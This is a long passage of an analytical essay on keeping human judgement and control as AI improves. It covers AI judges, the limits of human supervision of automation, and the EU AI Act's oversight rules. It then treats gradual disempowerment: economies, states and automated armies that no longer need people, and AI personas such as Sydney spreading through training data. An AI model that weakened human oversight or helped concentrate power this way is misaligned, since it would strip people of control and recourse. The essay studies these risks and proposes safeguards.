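The philosopher Tasioulas (2024), in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, argues for keeping human judges. A human judge commits herself to following the law, to applying it faithfully, and to the particular sentence she gives. He argues that an AI can't make these commitments because it can't step back and ask whether the law deserves them. He thinks an answerable judge is valuable even to people who lose, and that this is partly why people want their day in court when their chances are poor.

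Tasioulas accepts that people already answer for AI, since they design the systems and decide to use them, but thinks this is a different kind of responsibility from a judge's. The official who buys a sentencing system answers in a general way to everyone it affects, whereas a judge answers to the man in front of her for his sentence.

Whether that difference matters depends on why we want someone to be responsible. If we want compensation, a company can pay it even when no person made the decision, as a carmaker does for faulty brakes. If we want judges to be careful, responsibility matters for the results it produces. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh regards a judge's oath and sense of responsibility as means to sound decisions, and would accept AI judges if their opinions persuaded experts at least as well as human judges' opinions do. The argument from responsibility passes Susskind's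 test only if the offender is owed a person who will answer for the decision.

Even then, it could fail for a reason the test doesn't cover. Tasioulas discusses current AI and the kind of AGI that pursues whatever goal its makers gave it. An AI that could judge for itself whether its goals were worth pursuing might be answerable in his sense, whether or not it made better decisions.

### Judgement by a fellow human

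Tasioulas also argues that a defendant is owed judgement by someone like himself:

1. The law treats people as able to understand reasons and act on them.
2. A judge uses the same ability to apply the law, and a trial gives each side a chance to engage with the other's reasons.
3. This mutual recognition is valuable in itself, whether or not the verdict is right.
4. AI lacks the ability, so a defendant loses something when AI judges him, even if it gets every case right.

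He calls this value reciprocity and, in Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, also speaks of solidarity. Juries extend reciprocity by letting ordinary citizens help judge one another.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson make a related argument that anyone who judges others should be open to judgement too. A judge could one day be on trial herself, but nobody can send an AI to prison. According to Jotwell, they think this vulnerability makes judges take their decisions seriously. That benefit is a matter of results, and an AI might consider a case more carefully than a tired judge does. The principle that judges should themselves be open to judgement is harder to answer with better AI, because it does not depend on results.

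There is a little evidence that defendants care about this. The psychologist Mandeep Dhami reports that offenders she worked with preferred a human judge to an algorithm, even knowing that the human might make more errors. Dhami disagrees with them, but Tasioulas thinks they have noticed something important. The offenders may also have preferred a human because they hoped the errors would be in their favour.

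The strongest argument against human judges is that they sometimes judge very badly. In one study of the American asylum system, which assigned cases at random, one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another admitted 88%. An algorithm would at least give the same answer to the same application every time. Tasioulas replies that human judging always offers the possibility of real reciprocity, even when judges fall short of it. That possibility is little comfort to a refugee whose case goes to the judge who admits 5%. But Tasioulas claims only that we lose something real when we give up reciprocity, not that it must outweigh everything else.

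He similarly argues that a defendant should get the reasons that actually produced the decision. AI can be right for bad reasons. One system learned to tell wolves from huskies by checking for snow in the picture. An AI judge could write a persuasive legal opinion that had nothing to do with how it reached the sentence. Of his objections, this seems the least likely to last, because a better AI might give its real reasons, and human judges sometimes invent theirs afterwards too.

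### Choosing the aims

People could hand over individual decisions and still insist on choosing what AI is for:

1. An AI that makes decisions for a society has to serve some aims, and those aims can conflict.
2. People who have to live with the decisions are entitled to a say in the aims, even if someone else would choose better.
3. If AI chose the aims, people would lose that say.
4. So people have to choose them.

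The argument depends mainly on the second premise, which Tasioulas supports with the example of marriage. A person has reason to choose their own partner, even if a parent or a government data analyst would make a better choice. In *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* (2022), he extends this to politics, where taking part in decisions affirms people's standing as free and equal citizens. A government could perhaps make everyone happy by putting a drug in the water supply, but he thinks a good life involves doing worthwhile things and not just receiving the benefits.

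A more common argument for having people choose the aims is that AI might choose terrible ones. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that we had better be sure the purpose we put into a machine is the one we really want. Researchers now call this the alignment problem. The argument is an excellent reason for human control while the problem remains unsolved, but it is about results, so it would no longer hold if AI could reliably work out what was good for people. It also doesn't require people to do all the technical work. In 2022, OpenAI was already planning to train AI systems to do alignment research.

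Choosing the aims can be hard to separate from making the decisions. Tasioulas objects to treating bail as a simple prediction of whether the accused will flee or commit another crime. A court may also have to consider how serious the charge is and who will look after the accused's children. A legislature can list these considerations but can't settle in advance how much each should count in every case, so an AI that weighs them is in effect choosing some of the aims.

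He adds that such cases may have several reasonable answers and no best one. If so, AI can't outperform a judge by finding the best answer, which would make the judge's role unusually secure under Susskind's test. But letting AI choose also does less harm if all the answers it might choose are reasonable.

### A prison sentence and a diagnosis

Suppose 100 people plead guilty to similar burglaries. Human judges would give 20 of them sentences that are six months too long, while an AI would do this to only 5, and neither would make any other errors. Keeping human judges would mean that 15 more people spend an extra six months in prison, an average of about 27 days for each of the 100 offenders.

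If only results matter, the court should use the AI. On Tasioulas's view, the offender gets a judge in return for the 27 days, one who has listened to him and will answer for the sentence. Some offenders might think that a fair exchange. Far fewer would if the average were five years. Someone who believes that process always comes first would have to insist on a human judge even then.

The court could let each offender choose between a human judge and an AI. That would respect those who want a human judge without imposing one on the rest, but many offenders would pick whichever they expected to be more lenient. Victims and the public also have an interest in the sentence, so it isn't obvious that the offender alone should choose.

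Now suppose a woman has a lump and wants to know whether it is cancer. An AI would get 95 of 100 such cases right and a doctor 85. Insisting on the doctor would mean 10 more wrong diagnoses and give patients very little in return, since nobody is judging their conduct and the hospital can answer for mistakes. Tasioulas agrees that accuracy may be all that matters here.

Choosing her treatment is different. Chemotherapy might give her four more months but make her ill for most of them. An AI may know the odds better than any doctor, but it is up to her whether the months are worth it. Tasioulas begins his argument with a passage from Plato's *Laws* that contrasts a doctor who only gives orders with one who explains the illness and gets the patient's consent. She has a right to an explanation and a choice, however accurate the AI is.

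Leaving the decision to the patient doesn't guarantee the doctor a job, because an AI could explain the options and wait for her to decide. Susskind notes that doctors who have to justify a diagnosis often appeal to intuition, so the AI might even explain better. The patient's decision may be the one in medicine that we have most reason to leave to a person.

### The trouble with supervision

People who want humans to stay in charge often imagine someone who watches the AI and steps in when it goes wrong. In *Ironies of Automation*, which discusses industrial plants and aircraft, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) explained why this job is hard. She argued that designers automate because they think human operators are unreliable, and then leave the operators the tasks the designers couldn't automate.

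The job of an operator in an automated plant usually includes taking over in an emergency. By then, her skills have faded because the machine has been doing the work. The plant is probably also behaving strangely, so she needs more skill than usual. She has no feel for what the plant has been doing, either. Operators who ran plants by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that feel.

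Bainbridge worried that automated plants were relying on operators who had learned to run them by hand, and that the next generation wouldn't have those skills. Later evidence about pilots and, less clearly, doctors suggests she was right to worry.

Watching for errors is difficult too. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

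Even a perfectly alert supervisor would struggle to tell who is right when she and the computer disagree, because the company installed it to make better decisions than she does. Bainbridge calls this an "impossible task", and people who overrule a more accurate AI can make the results worse. An AI today can explain itself in words and flag doubtful cases, which makes the task easier than it was in 1983. But an explanation helps only if the supervisor can judge whether it is sound.

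Suppose a judge approves 40 AI-drafted criminal sentences a day, and one in 200 is badly wrong. In an eight-hour day, she has 12 minutes for each, and she sees a bad one about once a week. By then, she will probably be approving them almost automatically.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for part of each shift, or practise on a simulator. But a simulator cannot include faults that nobody has thought of. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice. If a plant could fail too fast for people to respond, she thought nobody should build it unless it had a reliable automatic response or the consequences of failure were acceptable.

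### Taking the blame

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that a human supervisor can similarly absorb the blame for an accident and protect the technology's reputation.

Her main example is the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear power station, in 1979. A valve had stuck open and cooling water was draining away, but the control room had no direct gauge of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps. The managers had known for weeks about problems with the pipe where the trouble began, but they hadn't shut down the reactor to fix it. Even so, early news reports mostly blamed human error. A presidential commission found failings throughout the system, but still wrote that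 the accident would have been minor "except for human failures".

Elish accepts that the operators made serious mistakes, but she objects that they took most of the blame for a system they only partly controlled. She sees the same danger with self-driving cars. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a safety driver sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. When Elish wrote, the driver faced a possible manslaughter charge. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

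These cases weaken the argument from responsibility as a defence of human supervisors. A person can properly answer for a decision only if she had the time, information and power to make a different one. The judge with 12 minutes for each sentence can sign her name and give the offender someone to blame, but he was supposed to get a judge who had weighed the reasons in his case.

### Aims, limits and appeals

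People can control an AI without checking everything it does. If an AI sentenced offenders, for example, a legislature could decide what sentencing is meant to achieve and forbid the AI to impose sentences longer than two years. Any offender could appeal to a human judge, who would hear the case afresh.

Suppose a court has 1,000 cases and 200 hours of judges' time. If the judges check every sentence, they have 12 minutes for each. If they hear only appeals, and 50 offenders appeal, they have four hours for each appeal, which is long enough to hear the offender's arguments and reach a decision they can honestly answer for.

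Tasioulas would object that the people who write the rules don't answer to each offender personally. The right to appeal meets much of this objection, because any offender who wants a human judge can have one. But it works badly for offenders who don't know their sentence is wrong or can't afford a lawyer. Offenders whose sentences are too light won't appeal, so prosecutors would need the same right, or judges would have to check a random sample of sentences.

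The judges would also need to stay in practice. A judge who hears only disputed cases may forget what an ordinary burglary looks like. Tasioulas warns that if people lose the skill of judging, they will find it harder to scrutinise the AI. One solution, as with Bainbridge's operators, would be for judges to decide some ordinary cases without AI.

Appeals can't undo harms like a car hitting a pedestrian, so people have to guard against those harms with limits they set beforehand, such as a low maximum speed near schools.

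### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI, which includes systems that sort job applications, mark exams or score people for credit. Article 14 of the Act requires companies to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the systems' limits, interpret their output, override them and stop them.

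The EU's AI Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. But when a system identifies people at a distance, for example by their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this rule for the police and border authorities.

Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on AI. If Bainbridge was right about attention, awareness alone won't keep them alert. An expert quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* complains that too many people see human oversight as a panacea.

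The rule doesn't apply yet. It was due to take effect for many systems on 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed it with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted that July, partly because the technical standards that help companies comply were late. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and migration, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards had come out by then.

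The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine practices that the Act prohibits, and AI judges are not among them. According to *Recital 61*, AI may support judges, but the final decision "must remain a human-driven activity". A recital helps courts interpret a law but doesn't create a duty by itself. The Commission gives the example of a system that finds similar past cases and drafts text for the final decision. It classes this system as high-risk, so a court could use it if it met the Act's requirements.

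An older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation, gives people some right to a human decision. Article 22, which has applied since 2018, restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect a person, such as refusing a loan, though it has exceptions. Tasioulas cites it as evidence that the right he defends is more than a philosophical idea.

### What leaders have called for

Pope Leo XIV and the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, have recently made broader demands, but these are statements of principle and create no legal duties. On 30 October 2026 the Pope told AI scientists that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight, according to Catholic World News's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (2026). That would cover the burglar's sentence, though "oversight" doesn't specify how much of the decision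 a person must make.

The Pope also warned that giving AI rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility. For example, if the law could hold an AI responsible, the AI itself might become a crumple zone in Elish's sense, taking the blame for the people who built it. The Pope added that many ethical principles are already known, and that the world needs institutions to apply them.

On 30 November Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, as the UK Prime Minister's Office reported in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026). Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek an agreement covering human oversight, risk disclosure and independent checks. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international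 agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

Burnham mainly warned that AI may soon be able to improve itself without human direction. That is a reason for people to keep control for as long as losing it would be dangerous. To justify keeping control permanently, he would also need to argue that people are entitled to run their own affairs, even if AI would run them better.

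## Would people keep their power if the economy no longer needed them?

People may be entitled to run their own affairs and still lose the power to do it. Much of ordinary people's power comes from being needed. Workers can strike, taxpayers can hide their income, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI did the work, produced the tax revenue and guarded the government, people could keep all their legal rights, but their rulers would no longer have to listen to them.

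### Losing control without a rebellion

Most warnings about losing control of AI describe systems that turn against people. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control even if no AI ever rebels. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Economies, governments and cultures now give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
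2. People influence them on purpose, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy. People also influence them without trying, because none of the three can work without people.
3. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in almost every role.
4. Companies and countries that replace people outcompete the ones that don't.
5. As economies, governments and cultures come to depend less on people, they serve people less.
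6. Each loss makes the others worse, until people can no longer reverse them.

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and most consumers earn their money by working. Companies therefore do well by selling things that workers want. If that income goes to the owners of AI instead, companies will sell to them. In the mild version of this future, people get richer but control less and less of what the economy does. In the severe version, they can't afford food because data centre operators have outbid them for land and energy.

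Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. Even a dictator needs police officers and soldiers, who may refuse to attack a crowd that includes their relatives. If AI did the surveillance, the policing and the fighting, a government could stay in power even if almost everyone hated it.

The argument about culture is less obvious. A belief that ruins the people who hold it tends to die out because too few healthy believers are left to pass it on. But if AI systems write and recommend most of what people read, a harmful idea could keep spreading without healthy believers. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile persona that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in later models' training data. Other companies' models could then adopt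 the same persona after a few lines of prompting. The example is weak, since people did most of the spreading and little harm came of it.

The argument is hard to dismiss because competition could produce this result even if nobody wants it. A bank whose managers check every AI decision may lose customers to one whose managers don't. The software company whose code reviewers couldn't keep up was under similar pressure.

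The historical claim in the second step is harder to assess. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive to their citizens largely because they needed them. Need can't be the only reason, since many governments also pay to care for people who will never work or fight. If governments do this because voters think it right, they might continue even after they no longer need their citizens.

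### How one loss leads to another

The usual proposal for replacing lost wages is to tax the owners of AI and share out the money. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the government would then have to keep serving people's interests without needing them. Suppose a nurse earns $60,000 a year and pays $15,000 of it in tax. If she loses her job to AI and the government pays her $45,000 a year, she has as much to spend as before. But while she was working, the government would have lost $15,000 a year in tax by driving her out of the country, and now it would save $45,000 a year by doing so.

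Other remedies have the same weakness. If people ask the government to protect them from manipulative AI content, they give it more power over what they read. If they make the government more directly democratic, any influence AI has had on public opinion will affect it more. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend those profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades.

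In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, Jan Kulveit complains that people keep shifting the problem elsewhere. When he raises lost wages, they say the state will redistribute. When he asks why the state would, they say democratic culture will make it. He finds each answer reasonable by itself but thinks they all fail because people are no longer needed. According to Qureshi, the researcher Rose Hadshar similarly expects economic losses to weaken people's ability to resist a small group gaining power.

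This is a good reason not to count redistribution, elections and public opinion as three independent safeguards. But the same connections can also help people keep their power. Voters who still have money can pay for campaigns and newspapers, which help them keep a government that protects their money. Kulveit and colleagues show how a decline could feed on itself once it started, without showing that it has to start.

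### States that live on oil

Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that governments invest in people because people bring in money and because they can threaten a leader's hold on power. Governments that get most of their revenue from oil already depend little on their citizens' work, and they gain little revenue by building schools. Drago and Laine expect governments and companies that get most of their revenue from AI to neglect people in the same way, and call this the intelligence curse.

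Equatorial Guinea did about as badly as they would predict. Between 1995 and 2014 it earned just over $8,000 a year per person from natural resources, most of which went to the president's circle. Child mortality fell from 263 deaths per 1,000 births in 1971 to 109 in 2010. Oman earned about as much per person and also had an autocrat who had ruled since the 1970s, but its child mortality fell from 159 to 9. Drago and Laine take this comparison from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who think rulers like Oman's built welfare states because they feared a revolt. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI, wrongly lists Oman and Saudi Arabia among oil states where most citizens live in abject poverty.

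Norway did better still. Its oil fund holds more than $1.7 trillion, over $300,000 for each Norwegian, and Norwegians are among the richest and freest people in the world. They had a stable democracy and an honest civil service long before they found oil. Drago and Laine accept that good government alone was enough in Norway, but doubt that many countries could copy it.

In a comment on *The Intelligence Curse: an essay series*, Simon Lermen objects that Norway and Congo, another of Drago and Laine's examples, differ in too many ways to prove anything about institutions. He is right about that pair, since Congo has also had decades of war. A 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which Drago and Laine cite, is better evidence. It found that most countries became less democratic after they discovered oil, but countries that were already fairly democratic did not. The resource curse's economic effects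 aren't inevitable either. In *Is the US Falling Victim to the Resource Curse*, Frankel (2026) argues that experience in Norway, Australia and Chile doesn't support the claim that oil and gas necessarily crowd out manufacturing.

Oil states give democracies some grounds for hope, but they don't show what would happen if a government didn't need people at all. Norway gets about 30% of its government revenue from oil, so it still needs people for much of the rest, and to run its hospitals and army. Oman's rulers had to worry about rebels, but Drago and Laine think that AI surveillance and cheap drones could make rebellion hopeless, leaving autocrats no reason to copy Oman. Oil states also have a reason to develop other industries because oil eventually runs out, whereas AI doesn't.

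AI differs from oil in ways that could make things better or worse. Oil earns large profits because few countries have it. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) acknowledges that AI companies may never earn such profits if they compete hard enough. Customers would then benefit from low prices, and nobody would have a fortune they could use to dominate a government.

The same paper assumes that in most countries, AI profits would go to foreign owners. In its main simulation, these profits equal about an eighth of the country's output. Such a country would be more like one that has to buy its oil than like Norway. It would also have less bargaining power. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) points out that oil companies had to go where the oil was, whereas AI companies offer to supply their product anywhere.

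### Can people keep power without working?

People can own things without working. The researcher Tom Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that if AI systems earn no wages, all income will go to the people who own capital, and they can have AI invest it for them. If AI systems do earn wages, governments can tax those wages at more than 50%. He accepts that only a small share of people own much capital, so he expects power to end up with a few people. He thinks this would be terrible for everyone else but wouldn't disempower humanity as a whole.

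Owners can lose power too. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, who held most of the wealth when the Industrial Revolution began but lost their position to entrepreneurs. Suppose a family's investments grow by 5% a year while the economy grows by 15%. After 20 years the family is 2.7 times richer, but its share of the economy has fallen by 84%. Most families would welcome the gain, but the smaller share becomes a problem if they have to bid against faster-growing owners for land or for a politician's attention. Kulveit and colleagues add that property rights depend on the government that enforces them, and that someone who loses her savings can't rebuild them if no one will hire her.

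Pensioners look like a good counterexample to the argument. They produce little for the market, but many democracies treat them generously because they vote. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on the legal status of AI agents, also predicts that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI even if AI controls much of the economy.

But pensioners have allies. Workers defend pensions because they expect to retire one day and don't want to support their parents alone. The soldiers who would have to put down a pensioners' revolt have parents too. If AI did all the work, everyone would be in the pensioners' position, with no workers or soldiers on their side.

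People would still have their votes, which matter as long as politicians who lose elections leave office. Today, a president who refuses to leave needs thousands of officials, police officers and soldiers to cooperate. With an automated army, he might need only the few people who can give it orders. It might therefore be much safer for people to lose their jobs in offices and factories than their jobs in the police and the army.

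Davidson mainly disagrees with Kulveit and colleagues about aligned AI, meaning AI that does what the people it works for want. He argues that truthful AI advisers would warn leaders who were about to lose control, and that there would be few enough leaders to agree on a response. He guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He also thinks that letting well-aligned AI make decisions could be good, because people are often selfish and incompetent.

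Kulveit responds by asking whom the AI is aligned with. He thinks the most capable systems will probably come from large companies and governments, so they will serve those institutions and not "you, personally". He doubts that the people nominally in charge of such institutions control them even now, and compares these leaders to the British king, who has no say over the taxes officials collect in his name.

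The comparison with kings doesn't quite fit, because British kings noticed that they were losing power and fought to keep it. Parliament beheaded one and drove another out of the country. Still, Kulveit has a point about whom AI will serve, since an AI adviser that is perfectly loyal to the interior ministry won't help the people the ministry is watching.

Assistants that work for citizens might help people keep some power. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) suggests that AI agents could claim benefits for people who find the forms too daunting, and could draft policy proposals and run campaigns for groups with no staff. But rich people could buy better agents and increase their advantage. If a tenants' association and a property company both get excellent agents, the tenants will be better organised than before, but the company may still be able to afford a hundred times as many agents.

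People may also fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society that slides towards disaster with hardly any opposition. Their scenario includes feedback that makes things worse but not feedback that corrects them. People act on what they expect, so fear of losing power could lead to strikes, new parties and bans long before AI can do every job. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of how 33 parliaments deal with AI and work, describes responses that go beyond compensating people who have already lost out, such as training workers in advance.

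Jedlička is right that the scenario leaves out too much politics, but his own forecast isn't reassuring, since it includes major social conflict. Davidson adds that a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and respond. However, their bargaining power may shrink during that time. A general strike is a serious threat only while employers need workers, so by the time people fully understand the problem, they may have little power to address it. Institutions can also be slow. The European Union, for example, has delayed its rule on human oversight.

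### What each safeguard would protect

Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment. Each existing proposal would block a different step in the argument.

| Safeguard | What it would stop | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Wide ownership of AI capital | People losing their income when wages disappear | People sell their shares, or a government seizes them |
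| Taxes on AI and payments to everyone | People losing their income when wages disappear | A government that no longer needs people cuts the payments |
| Legal limits on replacing people in government, courts and the police | Leaders no longer needing people's cooperation | Rival countries gain an advantage by having no limits |
| AI that makes workers more productive instead of replacing them | Employers no longer needing workers | Full automation becomes cheaper |
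| Assistants that are loyal to their users | People losing the ability to understand and resist what is happening | Companies and governments have better AI |

Ownership and transfers could provide the same income, but transfers are easier to take away. A parliament can cut a payment in its next budget, whereas it usually has to change the law, and perhaps the constitution, to confiscate shares. Norway's fund is between the two, because the state owns it on everyone's behalf. At a return of 3%, it could pay each Norwegian about $9,000 a year. To pay $40,000, the fund would have to be more than four times larger, and it is already exceptionally large.

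Transfers depend on how the tax that funds them is designed. A "token tax" would charge for AI use by the token, the small piece of text that language models process. *Position* argues that governments should pass one before they lose the incentive to look after citizens. According to *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, if the profits go abroad, a tax on robots as machines would miss most of them because they come from the software and designs. The paper finds that a levy at the source of those profits would reach them.

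A basic income keeps people fed, but it doesn't make a president need their consent. A law that required police officers, judges and soldiers to be human would help preserve that need, because they could refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues expect such legal limits on replacing people to be stopgaps, because companies and governments will try harder to get around a limit the more it disadvantages them. The disadvantage may vary a lot, though. A country might lose a war by insisting on human fighter pilots, but it could start with riot police, since keeping them human would give a foreign enemy very little advantage.

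Drago and Laine prefer to change the technology, by having developers build AI that helps people work and, later, AI that is loyal to individual users. They would also strengthen democratic institutions and protect the world against AI-related catastrophes, since fear of those is one of the main arguments for putting a few people in charge of AI. Their plan would keep people needed for longer, leaving more time to build the other safeguards. But if competition works as they describe, employers will stop paying for human help once it makes the results worse, as it already does in some tasks.

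People would also need to know whether they were losing power. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Taxes on companies supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil supplies about 75% of Saudi Arabia's. A sharp rise in the share from companies would be a useful warning, though it needn't mean democracy is failing, since Norway gets 30% of its revenue from oil and is still a democracy. Kulveit and colleagues would also track how many major corporate decisions AI makes and whether laws are becoming too complex for people to follow.

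### Does personal dependence make it worse?

A person who can't judge a tax bill without an AI assistant is easier to mislead about it. Officials who approve AI drafts without reading them give their ministry a reason to do without them. If enough citizens and officials relied on AI in these ways, governments could lose both their critics and their reasons to listen to people. A government that no longer needed educated workers might also spend less on schools, which would make people even more dependent on AI.

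*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) works out a mathematical version of this for one person. It measures the loss like this:

loss = what she could have achieved alone at the start − what she can expect to achieve now

If a person could have secured a result worth 10 without any AI, but can expect only 7 after years of taking an AI's advice, she has lost 3. In the model, the result she could guarantee by ignoring the advice gets worse as the AI's influence grows. The model assumes that her goals stay the same, so it leaves out the possibility that the AI changes what she wants. It is a theory about one person, with no government and no measurements of real people.

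There is very little evidence for the connection. Neither the experiments on learning nor the study of Claude conversations examined whether using an assistant affected an election, a budget or a court. The closest evidence is probably the interview study in New York, Berlin and Singapore. Its participants generally felt no better able to affect government, but they may have had just as little influence before they used a chatbot.

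Kulveit and colleagues' argument also applies if nobody becomes dependent on AI. Skilled, independent-minded people could still lose power if their government and employers had no use for them. They would probably notice sooner and organise better than less skilled people, but nobody has measured how much difference that would make. A researcher could start small, for example by checking whether town councils act more slowly on residents' complaints after council staff start to rely on AI.
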